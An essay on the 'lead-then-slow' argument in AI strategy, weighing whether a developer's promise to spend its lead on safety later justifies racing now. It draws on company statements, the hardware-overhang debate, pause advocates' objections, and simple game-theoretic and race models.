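# Does promising to slow down later license racing now? The critique of lead-then-slow reasoning in AI

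## The plan to lead first and slow down later

Lead-then-slow is a plan for building artificial intelligence (AI) safely under competition. A developer that takes the dangers seriously first builds the world's most capable systems. Later it slows down or pauses and uses its head start for safety work, meaning research on whether AI systems do what their developers intend and how to make them do so. Some AI companies and governments use this plan to defend their current speed. Critics doubt that the slowdown will come and think that promising it mostly makes it easier to hurry now.

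Suppose a company's best model is six months ahead of its rivals' models. The company warns in public about the dangers of AI, so a journalist asks the chief executive why it trained the model so fast. The executive answers that the lead will let the company slow down later. When models become really dangerous, it will have six months to make them safe, while a company in second place would have none. A critic objects that the company has already hurried and pushed its rivals to hurry too, but has only promised to slow down. A defender answers that if the company had held back, another company that has made no such promise would now be in front.

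### What a lead is and how a developer spends it

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, and also the developers who build them. Racing means speeding up capability work (making models able to do more) to be ahead of particular rivals. A lead is the number of months a rival would need to match the leader's present capability.

Nobody can observe in advance how long a follower will take to catch up, so researchers usually estimate a lead by finding out when the leader reached the follower's current level. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On its general index of capability, the open models had lagged by four months on average since January. For cyber capabilities alone, the gap was six to seven months, according to an October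 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A developer can therefore have different leads in different abilities, and the plan depends on its lead in whatever ability turns out to be dangerous.

Spending the lead means slowing capability work while ahead, letting rivals catch up while the leader does safety work. If the company in the example stops all capability work, a rival that keeps its speed draws level after six months. If the company halves its speed instead, the rival needs twelve months, in which time the company makes six months' worth of its usual progress. Either way, the company loses its lead and ends up six months behind its original schedule. A six-month lead therefore allows at most six months of delay, however the company spreads it, unless rivals slow down too.

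A leading developer that slows down to use up its lead is exercising unilateral restraint, which means slowing or stopping without any assurance that rivals will do the same. Unlike a follower, it can do this without falling behind. A developer that is six months ahead can pause for six months and end up level with its rivals, whereas a follower that pauses for that long falls six months further back.

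### The argument step by step

The plan consists of four premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whatever any one developer does.
2. The last stretch before it is the most dangerous part of the way, and the part where safety work achieves most.
3. Only a developer in the lead can slow down in that stretch without rivals passing it.
4. A careful developer in the lead would in fact slow down.
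5. Therefore careful developers should get ahead now.

The premise that powerful AI is coming anyway leaves only the question of who builds it first. Katja Grace disputed that premise in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), listing technologies of large apparent value that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, even without an explicit agreement between countries. Neither case involved a few rich companies openly competing to build the same product, so her examples weaken the claim that powerful AI is inevitable but don't settle what will happen with AI.

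The premise about the last stretch combines a claim about danger with a claim about research, and the plan needs both. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, states the research claim most plainly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment (whether their aims match those of their makers) would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about alignment from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a month of delay is worth more late than early, and it can make sense to give up early months to gain late ones. In 2022, people had already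 given Grace a similar reason for not slowing AI, proposing to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work.

If rivals do not slow down too, the arithmetic above implies that only a leader can slow down safely. A developer can offer the first three premises as descriptions of the world, but the fourth, that it would slow down, is a conditional commitment, a promise to take a stated step if a stated condition is met. To keep it, the developer has to recognise the dangerous stretch when it arrives, still have a lead then, and be willing to give up the income the lead brings.

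The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that getting ahead now does not bring the dangerous period closer by more time than the lead is worth.

### Three early statements of the plan

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter for its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company feared that the late stage of development would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be that the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also said that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone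 would not be enough.

The plan includes leading now and slowing down near the end. But OpenAI's promise applies only when someone else is closer to AGI. It does not oblige OpenAI to slow down when OpenAI is ahead, which is the case that lead-then-slow reasoning is about. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) restated the promise as assisting other organisations instead of racing them late in development. Euronews (2026) reported that by April 2026 OpenAI would no longer step aside in this way.

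In October 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander described a pure form of the plan in *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten post about an online debate over pausing AI. He gave the name "surgical pause" to a halt with carefully chosen timing and length. It would start just before AI becomes dangerous, because alignment researchers work better with more advanced models to experiment on, and it would last almost as long as the lead. Alexander reasoned that if the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the right length would be 1.9999 years. He noted that a single leading company could in theory do this alone, although coordination would allow more time.

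Alexander acknowledged that nobody may know when dangerous AI is near or how long the lead is, and he reported that supporters of the surgical pause wanted to be very conservative about both. He also doubted how much better the research would get with later models, since the handful of alignment researchers he had asked still had plenty to do with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. According to him, OpenAI and an earlier incarnation of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, had promised to use up their leads when the time came, "with varying levels of believability". If he was thinking of OpenAI's Charter, he read more into it than its wording supports. The surgical pause is a plan for using a lead that a developer already has. It doesn't include speeding up to get one, so a person can accept Alexander's reasoning about timing and reject the conclusion that careful developers should get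 ahead now.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that if the democracies had a clear lead over China, they might "spend" part of it on putting interpretability on a firmer footing and still get to powerful AI first. Interpretability is research into the inner workings of AI models, and Amodei hoped it would yield a kind of brain scan that could reveal whether a model lies or seeks power. He expected a reliable version within five to ten years, but thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Export controls on advanced chips were meant to help provide the extra time. He argued that a lead of one or two years could decide whether the tools worked in time, and that if the US and China reached powerful AI together, geopolitical pressure would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

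Amodei gave figures for this plan in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. He said that with a two-year lead, perhaps six months could go to safety. That is a quarter of the lead, whereas Alexander's formula would use nearly all of it. Amodei added that the approach might prove futile.

The plan in the April essay relies on export controls to hold the rival back, so it gives Anthropic no particular reason to race other American companies. Governments have since made their own versions of the argument, and these often do call for more speed at home. The plan also assumes that a careful leader would slow down, which Amodei seriously doubted. In a footnote, he wrote that the economic value of AI made companies unlikely to slow down even within the democracies. He compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with one's toe, and thought it "just barely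 possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged.

More recent versions are closer to operating plans. Anthropic's written safety policy now has a clause about its lead. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted strategies by how much political support each needs and how much time it would yield. Strong international cooperation might give ten years, and a lead secured by the US government one to three. In his Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months to use for safety work. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a strategy for a hypothetical developer named Magma, includes a long coordinated pause among its possible end points. It also considers letting others overtake Magma, which recalls the OpenAI Charter.

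### Two arguments that resemble the plan

People often confuse lead-then-slow with the bare argument "if we don't, they will". That argument rests on replacement, the claim that if one developer holds back, another will do the same work at nearly the same time. It includes no promise to slow down, and taken alone it would justify full speed to the end, because the rivals will still be there. Lead-then-slow needs replacement to hold today, when it excuses building, and to fail for some months in the last stretch, when the leader stops and its lead is supposed to mean that nobody else can do the same work yet. Amodei moved from one argument to the other within a few sentences in the ChinaTalk interview. He first called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and then proposed building up a margin, part of which could go to safety.

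The plan to lead first and slow down later is easier to distinguish from the wish to win for profit or power in theory than in practice. A company that wants the market, or a government that wants military superiority, has a strong reason to get ahead but none to slow down afterwards. Until it is time to slow down, however, developers with either motive buy chips, hire researchers and release models as fast as they can. The same company can also have both motives. An outsider who wants to know which motive is at work has little to go on except whether the developer has stated in advance what would make it slow down, and whether anyone else can check.

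In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also gave a reason for leading that belongs to neither group. He described a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He denied that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He argued that a company in front is better able to get others to follow, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

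### The critique and the main reply

Critics of lead-then-slow see that acceleration as the real effect of the plan. They argue that promising a later slowdown licenses racing now, because it gives developers a reason or an excuse for racing that they would otherwise find harder to defend. The acceleration is certain, but the slowdown depends on conditions that the developer itself will judge. Every developer can think of itself as the careful one and make the same argument, and each one that acts on it gives the others more reason to hurry. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, made a version of this charge against Anthropic. He wrote that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, the company induces others to race too, and that it could have set the example from second place. Critics add that leaders rarely stop once they are in front, because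 by then they have the most to lose.

Defenders of the plan answer that holding back now would be worse. Grace, who does not share this view, summarised it fairly in 2022 as the worry that pressure to slow down would fall mostly on the United States and on the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones would build advanced AI first. Alexander made the same point about a voluntary pause, which the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a careful developer that declines to build AI at all may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers, although he called building it too fast reckless. Defenders can also point out that some developers have begun to slow down. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in November 2026 Anthropic put off the first stage of training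 its next model until at least January.

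## How the plan can license racing

Critics who say that promising to slow down later licenses racing now may mean one of three things. Some mean that a careful developer follows the plan in good faith, which speeds up the whole field. Others mean that the developer already wanted to race and adopted the plan as a justification. Still others mean that developers use the promise in public to weaken the case for regulation. Any one of these charges could be true of a company without the others, and each requires different evidence.

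### Sincere reason, rationalisation and public cover

Critics can argue that the plan encourages racing without accusing anyone of bad faith. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival will act as responsibly. If he is right, the plan can do harm even if Anthropic eventually keeps its promise, because rivals can react to its lead as soon as they see it by spending more and releasing sooner.

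A critic could test this charge by looking for rivals that changed their budgets or release dates because a careful developer had moved ahead, then comparing the time lost with the time the developer later gave back by slowing down. To refute the charge, a defender would have to show that the rivals would have gone just as fast anyway, or that the developer's safety work was worth more than the time lost.

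To accuse someone of rationalising is to question their motives, but people can rationalise without lying. Scott Alexander drew this distinction in a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He imagined an oil company that has always behaved like a normal oil company, has no plans to change, and promises to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite point in the future. He asked whether its managers were lying, and also whether honest managers would let profit bias them into waiting for a final proof of crisis that never comes.

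The best evidence of whether a developer sincerely believes in the plan is what it does when one of the plan's premises fails. A sincere believer should change course, while someone who is rationalising will find a new reason for the same conduct. One commenter on a 2025 post by the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark had once believed in building AI before someone evil did. The commenter gave that up on realising how hard alignment is, as a sincere believer would. A profit motive alone is much weaker evidence of rationalising. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and out of fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan also reported. A company with both motives may still mean what it says about safety.

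The charge of public cover is that by assuring legislators and the public that they will slow down when it matters, developers reduce the demand for rules that would make them do so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised this worry about Amodei's September essay. He asked whether the public should let the AI industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection holds even if Amodei's concern is genuine. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued more broadly in *The AGI Mythology* that the promise of AGI arriving soon skews many debates about how AI affects society.

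The best test of this charge is how a company acts when a specific binding rule is up for decision. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (2026), the campaign group ControlAI set out OpenAI's record. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulating AI was important. By 2025 OpenAI was warning that regulation would weaken America's advantage over China and pushing for federal action to override state AI rules. In spring 2026 it endorsed state legislation in Illinois, including a bill that, in ControlAI's account, would largely shield it from liability. ControlAI concluded that each position pleased a different audience and none bound the company to change course.

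This is fair evidence that a company is using the plan as cover, although a company can also change its lobbying because it sees the risks or the politics differently. Anthropic's recent record is evidence against cover. In November 2026 Amodei proposed federal legislation with mandatory testing and limits on the speed of AI development. Mowshowitz, usually a critic, strongly agreed with his demands that states stay free to go further and that compliance not protect companies from liability. A company that wanted only cover would have little reason to ask for either. Still, an essay doesn't bind Anthropic as a law would, so its conduct once a bill is before Congress will be better evidence.

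### When every developer is the careful one

Under lead-then-slow reasoning, careful developers should get ahead, but there is no test of who is careful. A reader of *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic post about AI that improves AI, argued that to justify carrying on, a company's leaders need only presuppose that they have better alignment techniques than their competitors and care more about alignment. The reader thought Anthropic had good reasons to believe this about itself. But if several companies believe it about themselves, each will race for the sake of safety.

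The history of the leading companies fits this objection quite well. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In a May 2015 email that their later litigation made public, Altman told Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace then left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would build it and, he hoped, build it well.

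Amodei wrote that by building carefully and setting an example, Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. Unlike the other founding accounts, his does not say that the company had to be first. He published it in 2026, so it is a recollection rather than a document from the time.

DeepMind fits this argument least well, because in 2010 it had no leading rival to pre-empt. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, by the blogger natezsharpe, collects warnings from the heads of all four companies. In October 2023 DeepMind's Hassabis wanted the world to take AI as seriously as climate change, and Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. But the argument also requires the claim that somebody else would do worse, and the founders of OpenAI and xAI said something close to that.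 By this reasoning, people who feared a race increased the number of leading laboratories from one to four.

The companies may still differ in how careful they are. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that neither was acting responsibly, but he judged that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake and that Anthropic's staff had. Such a difference, if real, would give one developer a better claim to lead. The symmetry objection shows only that a developer's confidence in its own care is not evidence that it is careful, because its rivals are just as confident. Outsiders would need something they can check, such as audits or a record of delays that cost the company money.

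Grace worked through a simple game that shows how two developers can end up racing when neither wants to. Building AI costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which everyone loses ten units. If there is no disaster, a developer that built alone takes ten units from the one that did not. The expected payoffs to one developer are:

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
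|---|---|---|
| **The developer holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **The developer builds** | −1 | −6 |

If a developer expects its rival to hold back, it does best by holding back too, because building alone loses it one unit and brings equal chances of losing ten and gaining ten. If it expects its rival to build, it does better by building, since it then loses six units on average instead of ten. If each expects the other to build, both build and lose six on average, although they could have lost nothing by holding back. Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers. With a very low chance of disaster both would always build, and with a very high one neither would. So a developer in this game may be reasoning correctly when it cites its rival's conduct as its reason to build, even though both developers do badly as a result.

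Grace also built a model in which developers differ in how well they would use AI, which is closer to what defenders of the plan have in mind. In one case that seems to favor racing, the rival puts all its effort into capabilities and is somewhat more likely to misuse a success. Unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Yet in her model the careful developer should put all its effort into safety and give up any chance of being first, because half of its safety work also benefits the rival. A half-safe rival winning is better than a careful developer winning with no time for safety. This result depends heavily on how much of the safety work reaches the rival, and the case for racing would be stronger if rivals ignored the careful developer's research. Grace claimed only that the right speed is far from obvious.

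*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, presents a related model in which many firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. None of them needs to be reckless or dishonest, so the model supports the charge that firms can race for sincere reasons. However, it treats the firms as competitors for a prize and does not show how much a real developer's concern for safety would change its choice.

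### The hardware overhang

Altman gave a reason for moving early that depends less on rivals, and his later conduct makes it a useful case for testing whether such reasons are rationalisations. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he considered whether AGI would come soon or late, and whether the takeoff from the first AGI to much more powerful successors would be slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" was short timelines with a slow takeoff. He added that coordination seemed easier with short timelines, and that there would be "less of a compute overhang".

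A compute overhang, or hardware overhang, is a stock of computing power that developers are not yet using for the most advanced AI but could suddenly switch to it. If AGI arrives while suitable chips are scarce, the first systems will need a large share of them, and progress can go little faster than factories can make more. If it arrives decades later, when powerful chips are cheap and plentiful, developers could run thousands of fast copies almost at once. On this reasoning, an early AGI leads to a gentler takeoff, giving people more time to study each system before the next one arrives. In the same OpenAI post, Altman expected that coordination to slow down "at critical junctures" would be important, and that the most advanced projects might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models.

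The argument about overhang depends on chips being scarce. But by early 2024 Altman was trying to raise money for chip factories, with talk of $7 trillion. The journalist Garrison Lovely contrasted the two in *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* (2024). The plans kept growing. *Artificially incautious*, a July 2025 briefing in The Economist, put Altman's intended spending at $500 billion in America alone, and in a later comment Lovely counted up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals that OpenAI had secured during 2025.

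Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, see the episode as proof of bad faith. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that people worried about AI made the argument first, that Altman adopted it as his "excuse" for rushing ahead, and that his rush for hardware then showed the excuse to be insincere. They also reject the argument itself. An AI that needs much of the world's computing power might still discover better algorithms or chip designs, and thousands of faster AIs could follow soon afterwards. If training uses up the available chips, finishing it frees them to run many copies, so AI capabilities could still leap without idle hardware beforehand.

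In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz defended the general idea more carefully than Altman did. They thought it plausible that the overhang is low now compared with later. They also argued that a ban on large training runs would increase it, because chips would pile up during the ban. But they listed sudden increases in the capital available for computing as a possible cause of a jump in supply. Defenders of the overhang argument therefore have reason to worry about the kind of spending Altman sought.

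In the discussion under Lovely's article, readers also tried to reconcile Altman's argument with his chip plans. One defender proposed that heavy spending on chips makes a slow takeoff more likely, because the economy has time to adapt as AI gradually improves. Another argued that new AI chips are specialised and would go straight into use, so no idle stock would build up and developers would get constant feedback. A critic replied with two thought experiments. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and the takeoff would be extremely fast, so speeding everything up does not always make the takeoff gentle. If everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years, the takeoff would be exactly as fast as before, so delay alone does not make it worse. The effect of speeding up or delaying depends on which bottleneck holds AI back. If it is chips, as Altman's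 argument implies, then relieving the shortage is the last thing anyone should do. The first defender conceded they had perhaps got "carried away", and argued instead that the chip plans were mostly aspiration and that whatever came of them would have happened anyway.

Altman's best available defence is that chips in constant use create no overhang, because an overhang consists of unused computing power. But if building more chips is safe as long as developers use them at once, the overhang argument favours no particular speed and so gives no reason to hurry. Altman may also have changed his mind about the argument. He would then have one less reason for wanting AGI early, and one would expect him to want it a little less urgently, yet the spending rose. I would not call this proof of insincerity, since a chief executive has other reasons for buying chips, but it is what one would expect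 to see if the argument were a rationalisation.

The overhang argument is also hard to reconcile with lead-then-slow. If a developer slows down later while chip factories keep running, unused computing power accumulates during that time, and progress may jump when the slowdown ends. Anyone who hurries now to avoid an overhang should therefore want the later pause to include limits on computing power, as Altman suggested in a 2023 post.

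### The objections of pause advocates

People who want to halt or ban the most advanced AI development generally accept that developers face competitive pressure. The campaign group PauseAI describes companies and countries as stuck in a race to the bottom, and Amodei uses the same phrase for what commercial incentives can produce. PauseAI and Amodei disagree about whether a well-meaning company that joins the race makes it better or worse.

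Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, divided people concerned about AI safety into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it thinks superintelligence is inevitable and its own company or country had better build it first. Camp B wants nobody to race. He added that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines. He had invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign a statement against building superintelligence under present conditions, and none did. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he wrote that "the only winners will be machines" if the United States fights China in an AGI race.

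Several readers objected that the two camps leave out a common position. One of them favoured both ambitious global coordination and safety work for a world that fails to coordinate, and held that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. The post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* also rejects Tegmark's framing as counterproductive. His link between racing and voluntary commitments has weakened now that Amodei asks for binding law, but his complaint about the past still stands. He told Axios, in remarks carried in 2026 by Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

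*The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, compiles the case against the AGI race. Two of its five authors, Alfour and Andrea Miotti, also helped write *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, which identifies a "dominance doctrine" that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. A developer that believes this has a reason to race even if its rivals have good intentions.

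Some pause advocates go further and claim that a careful laboratory, once successful, ends up opposing a slowdown. They argue that a company that loudly insists on stopping until its product is provably safe will struggle to attract investors and talented staff, so the laboratory will resist any rule that substantially slows its current work. Its success also makes the race feel closer to everyone else. These advocates also point out that laboratories wanted to wait for tests to show danger before deciding what to do, whereas many other industries must show that a product is safe. Defenders reply that a rule binding all competitors need not hurt any one of them, and that large companies have often supported regulation that slowed their industries down.

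Anthropic's conduct supports part of this claim. ControlAI recalled that Amodei once called pausing AI development the most extreme version of an extreme position. In June 2026, a CNN interviewer asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark answered that the company would keep building. In November Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also asked for laws that would slow frontier development, including Anthropic's, so the company does not simply oppose slowing down.

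### Amodei's reply and the tension he admits

Amodei denied that the "Race to the Top" means rushing to build safe AI first, which is how Coxon read Anthropic's strategy. He described the "Race to the Top" as working mainly through recruitment. Many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each one to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Almost without fail, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said so. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He also wrote that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

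This answers the charge of rationalisation better than the charge that acting on sincere reasons still speeds up the field. Anthropic's rivals respond to its models whatever its intentions, and Amodei grants that being ahead accelerates the field. He also concedes in a footnote that the mechanism still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. The case for leading therefore depends on whether the extra influence of being first outweighs the extra acceleration. Amodei believes that Anthropic's track record validates the strategy, but he doesn't estimate either effect. Mowshowitz considers the record mixed, because Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

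How much good the example can do also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate". If he is right, raising other companies to that standard would not justify speeding them up. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) wrote that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

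## Time gained at the end against time lost on the way

Even if a developer sincerely intends to slow down later, the plan is worthwhile only if the time gained at the end is more valuable than the time everyone loses along the way because of its racing.

### A simple accounting

The accounting below is a device for making this comparison, not a published model, and its numbers are only examples. It uses six quantities:

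- A is the number of months by which one developer's racing brings dangerous capability forward for everyone.
- L is that developer's lead in months, and f is the share of the lead that it would spend.
- p is the chance that this developer, once in the lead, would slow down.
- p′ is the chance that whoever led otherwise would slow down.
- v is the worth of a month of safety work in the last stretch, relative to a month now.

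The plan gains more than it costs only if

v × f × L × (p − p′) > A

Suppose the company with the six-month lead would use half of it to slow down. If safety work is worth three times as much in the last stretch as it is now, those three months equal nine months of work today. But the company might not slow down, and a different leader might have. If the company has a 30 percent chance of slowing down and the other leader a 10 percent chance, having this company in front raises the chance by 20 points. The expected gain is 0.2 times nine months, or 1.8 months, so the plan helps only if the company's racing brought dangerous capability forward by less than that. If the company has an 80 percent chance of slowing down, the limit is 6.3 months.

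The result depends on how much more likely this leader is to slow down than the alternative, not on how careful it is in general. A company may hire better safety researchers and publish more candid reports than its rivals, but if it is no more likely to slow down than they are, its lead is expected to add no time at the end, and any time lost to its racing is a net loss.

The formula leaves out several things that favor the plan. A careful leader may build safer systems than a careless one even at full speed, persuade others to copy its practices, and keep the technology away from someone who would misuse it. The formula also leaves out the risks that the leader misjudges when the last stretch begins or that unused chips pile up while it waits. It treats every month of slowdown as equally useful, although the first weeks may bring most of the benefit, and it assumes that the alternative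 leader would have the same lead and be equally willing to use it to slow down.

### Early and late safety work

The main argument for a high v is Amodei's, that models in 2023 were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. But v compares the last stretch with the present, and Amodei now calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight and wants developers to slow down. If he is right about the models, a month of safety work is worth far more in 2026 than it was in 2023, and v has fallen. His argument can therefore excuse a company for not pausing in 2023, but it gives the same company less reason to race now.

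Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they give two reasons to expect late safety research to be worth more. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not apply to stronger ones. Capable systems can also do some of the research, as OpenAI hoped when it planned to build a human-level automated alignment researcher.

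They answer that racing would undermine safety research because it leaves less time for that research at every level of capability. The formula counts each month lost to racing as a month of work now, but a race that speeds up all of AI development also shortens its final stage, so some of the lost months come from that stage. If all of them did, each would also be worth v, so v would cancel out and the limit would be 0.6 months for a leader with a 30 percent chance of slowing down and 2.1 months for one with an 80 percent chance.

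Nate Soares gave a different reason for a low v in *a note about differential technological development*, which distinguishes work that people can do in parallel from work that takes a long time however many people join in. In his toy example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year chunks, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away and someone brings it forward by two years, the 25-year pieces can't be finished in time, even if that person completes all 900 years of the parallel work in exchange.

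For this kind of work, a month at the end is worth as much as a month now, because only the total time matters. So v is 1, and the limits are again 0.6 and 2.1 months. Soares also imagined a conscientious researcher who advances capabilities now but is willing to pause at the brink. He doubted that much time would be left by then, partly because other people would be making the same discoveries.

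Commenters under his post disagreed about how much of alignment is like this. One pointed out that engineering work can be split among many people, as the speed of wartime technological progress suggests, and that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory. The reply was that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large teams help only once someone knows how to solve it in principle. Another commenter argued that researchers sometimes do need better systems, since people can mostly interpret what the parts of a deep image-recognition network respond to, but not those of a shallow network trained on handwritten digits. That supports waiting for a certain level of capability, but not for the most capable system possible.

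AI systems that do research could make late work more productive, but only where the work can be done in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the general reason, which is that two teams doing the same research produce little more than one. Thousands of AI researchers could test many safety methods in a month but might still have to wait for one result before starting on the next.

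A plan can also be worth following because people die during a delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumed that people now have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97 percent. When he allowed safety work to reduce the risk over time, the best delay was usually zero or a single-digit number of years, but longer if the initial risk was very high and safety progress was slow. For many settings he recommended moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

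Bostrom's argument is the strongest case for hurrying early and slowing late, because he counts the months lost to racing as partly a gain. The argument depends heavily on whose lives count. He considered only people alive now, and he noted that in earlier work he had found that very long delays can be best if future generations also count. He also warned that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

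### How much time racing costs

A is hard to observe, because nobody can see how fast rivals would have gone otherwise. But it equals the company's lead plus any time by which racing speeds up the rival, or minus any time by which it slows the rival down. Suppose a rival would reach dangerous capability in 36 months if the company did not race. If the company races, gains a six-month lead and has no effect on the rival, it gets there in 30 months, so A is six. If the rival is alarmed and speeds up, getting there in 32 months, a company six months ahead arrives in 26, so A is ten. If the company instead draws away chips and researchers so that the rival needs 40 months, the company arrives in 34, so A is two.

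In general, A equals the lead plus the number of months by which the race speeds up the closest rival. A developer that gains a six-month lead purely by its own speed therefore takes six months from the world. With the other example numbers, the plan then gains more time than it loses only if the developer has at least a 77 percent chance of slowing down. Even at 80 percent, the plan fails if the race speeds up the closest rival by more than about nine days.

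Gaining a lead by holding a rival back loses much less time on the way. By this measure, the plan in Amodei's April 2025 essay, which relied on export controls, does better than a plan to outrun other American companies. The replacement argument, that others would make the same advances anyway, doesn't justify the second kind of plan. Where it holds, racing brings the danger forward very little, but it also produces very little lead to use for slowing down.

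How rivals react is the main subject of formal race models.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

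After that, only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team adds an ε chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(e × n). If μ is at least e × n, they choose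 complete safety.

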